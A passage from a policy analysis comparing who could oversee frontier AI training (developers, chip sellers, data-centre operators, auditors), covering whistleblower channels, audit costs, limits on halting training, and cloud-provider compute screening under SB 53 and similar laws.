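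New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois requires large developers to let employees report anonymously, to update them monthly on what happens to the report, and to give directors a summary every quarter. Employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general. The European Commission opened a confidential channel for reports about the AI Act in November 2025.

People inside a company also have reasons to keep quiet. Many own shares that could lose value in a scandal, and their next employer may be a rival that dislikes whistleblowers too. A government that depended on them to report violations would miss some and wouldn't know how many.

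### How the candidates compare

| Who carries the duty | Independence from the developer | Coverage of in-house training | Cost | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Complete, if it reports honestly | Low, since it already keeps the records | Low |
| Chip seller | Good for Nvidia; none where the developer designs the chip | Shows capacity but not use | Low for sales records, higher for tracking | Low for sales records, high if chips report their work |
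| Operator or landlord | Weak with a single tenant | Leased sites only, and mostly just their electricity use | Low | Low |
| Auditor | Fair, depending on who chooses and pays | Potentially complete | Highest | Highest |

The auditor is the only candidate that could be both independent and well informed. Audits cost more than the other options, but even a $10 million audit would equal about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Audits work best when the developer also has a duty to keep records and report, which gives the auditor something to check. Sales and electricity records are cheap enough to add, and they would make it harder for a developer to keep false records consistent.

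None of the four could easily stop a training run. A cloud provider can cut off a customer the same day, but an auditor who finds a problem in a developer's own building can only report it, and a landlord who turns off the power risks a ruinous lawsuit unless the law requires the shutoff. To halt in-house training, officials would need the power to order a stop. SB 53 doesn't give California that power, and the Commission's strongest orders concern models on the market.

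### What cloud screening would still add

A rule for cloud providers would cover some developers that are exempt from the heaviest duties in the three states' laws. Those duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, but a developer can train a very large model before it earns anything. A training run of 10^26 operations on 32,500 H100s for 90 days takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $175 million at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up could pay that with investors' money. SB 53 would still require the start-up to report critical incidents, but not to publish a framework or send the state regular summaries of internal risks. Such a start-up would probably rent its chips, so a provider would know how many it was using.

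Cloud screening would also be faster. A provider can count chip-hours as the customer uses them, while an Illinois audit happens once a year and a transparency report comes out only when the developer is ready to release the model. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which still rent most of their computing, the auditor could request and add up each provider's records instead of relying on the developer's logs.

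For Google and Meta, cloud screening would add a check only on the capacity they rent from others.
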